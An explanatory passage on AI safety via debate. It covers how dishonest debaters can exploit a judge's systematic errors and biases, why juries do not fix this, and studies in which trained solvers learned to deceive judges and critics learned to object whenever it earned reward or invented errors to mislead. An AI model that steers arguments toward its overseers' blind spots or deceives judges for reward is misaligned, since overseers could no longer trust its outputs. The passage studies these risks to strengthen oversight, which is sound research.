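Judges make random mistakes, which often cancel out over many verdicts, and systematic ones, which recur whenever the same kind of claim comes up. In *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026), Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata show that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, as Carro and colleagues report. In his talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris explains that such debaters can steer their arguments towards the judge's blind spots.

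Suppose a judge gets one claim in 50 wrong, always in the same way. On claims picked at random, it is 98% accurate. But a dishonest advocate may have 50 different ways to argue its case, each ending in a different claim. If these claims are independent, the chance that the judge gets at least one of them wrong is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

A trained advocate may have learned from earlier verdicts which false claim the judge will believe, which an untrained advocate doesn't know. Its opponent can identify the false claim and still lose, because the judge believes it. This differs from an obfuscated argument, where neither advocate knows where the error is.

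Nearly all the experiments with either stand-in report average accuracy, which hides this risk. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their results concern the average case, because their debaters defended fixed statements and couldn't look for claims the judge was likely to get wrong.

In Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues' *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), rhetoric aimed at known biases also swayed people, shifting the verdicts of 369 participants by 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used it.

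Voudouris proposes juries as a partial remedy. If three jurors are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 78% of the time. But on a question where a shared bias makes each juror wrong 60% of the time, the majority is wrong 65% of the time, and with 11 jurors about 75%. Adding jurors therefore makes the verdict less reliable on the questions that a trained advocate would look for. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) also treats such errors as a weak point of debate and looks for changes to the protocol that would partly compensate for them.

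### Whether untrained advocates predict trained ones

An experiment with prompted advocates can show how a judge handles the models as they are when training begins. Wells and colleagues argue that it may also indicate how training will change the advocates at first, but not how they will behave by the end of training.

The prediction has held so far with hidden texts, since training produced the same contrast between debate and consultancy that Khan and colleagues found with prompted advocates. But the evidence is one study with a small model, and the software that verified quotes blocked the kind of fabrication that DeepMind's critic relied on.

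For weaker judges, results from untrained advocates are a poorer guide to the effects of training. Most of Kenton and colleagues' judges in 2024 gained little or nothing from debate over answering alone, but training with debate could still help. Their experiment measured the judge's verdicts, while the later study measured how the solver changed during training. At the start of training, a critic can't improve the solver's answers, because it speaks only after the solver has finished. The benefit appeared later, when the solver trained without a critic had learned to deceive its judge.

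Training can also remove the behaviour that made an untrained protocol succeed. The critics in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* were free to agree with a correct solution, and judges gained a lot from their sincere opinions. DeepMind's critic was also free to agree, and its default instructions told it to confirm correct solutions. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, because it earned reward only when the judge rejected the solution. When a critic nearly always objects, the judge learns almost nothing from the objection itself and has to assess the reasons given. A test before training would have measured a more honest critic than the one the judge later faced.

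Training also overrode some instructions to deceive. The researchers told some solvers to give wrong answers, and one of them wrote early on, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Late in training, these solvers ignored the instruction and solved the problems, which was the easier way to win. This limits what experimenters can learn by telling an honesty-trained model to lie, because a reward that favours something else can override both the instruction and the earlier honesty training. With the weakened judge, however, critics told to mislead kept inventing errors throughout training, because those errors persuaded it.

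Selecting from many samples can substitute for training and takes less compute. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini debating before several weaker judges on programming, logic puzzles and formal proofs. Selecting arguments that pleased the judge sometimes led to overfitting, and more rounds of debate reduced it. DeepMind's experiments with the weakened judge suggest the same.

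The two studies had different results on whether the critic needs to improve along with the solver. Gould and colleagues found that improving the solver against a fixed critic worked about as well as improving both. In DeepMind's preliminary experiments, fixed critics were no better than having no critic, and the researchers concluded that the critic has to be trained alongside the solver. The tasks and models differed, so it is unclear whether selection missed something that only training would reveal. Running both methods on the same problems with the same judge would help settle this.
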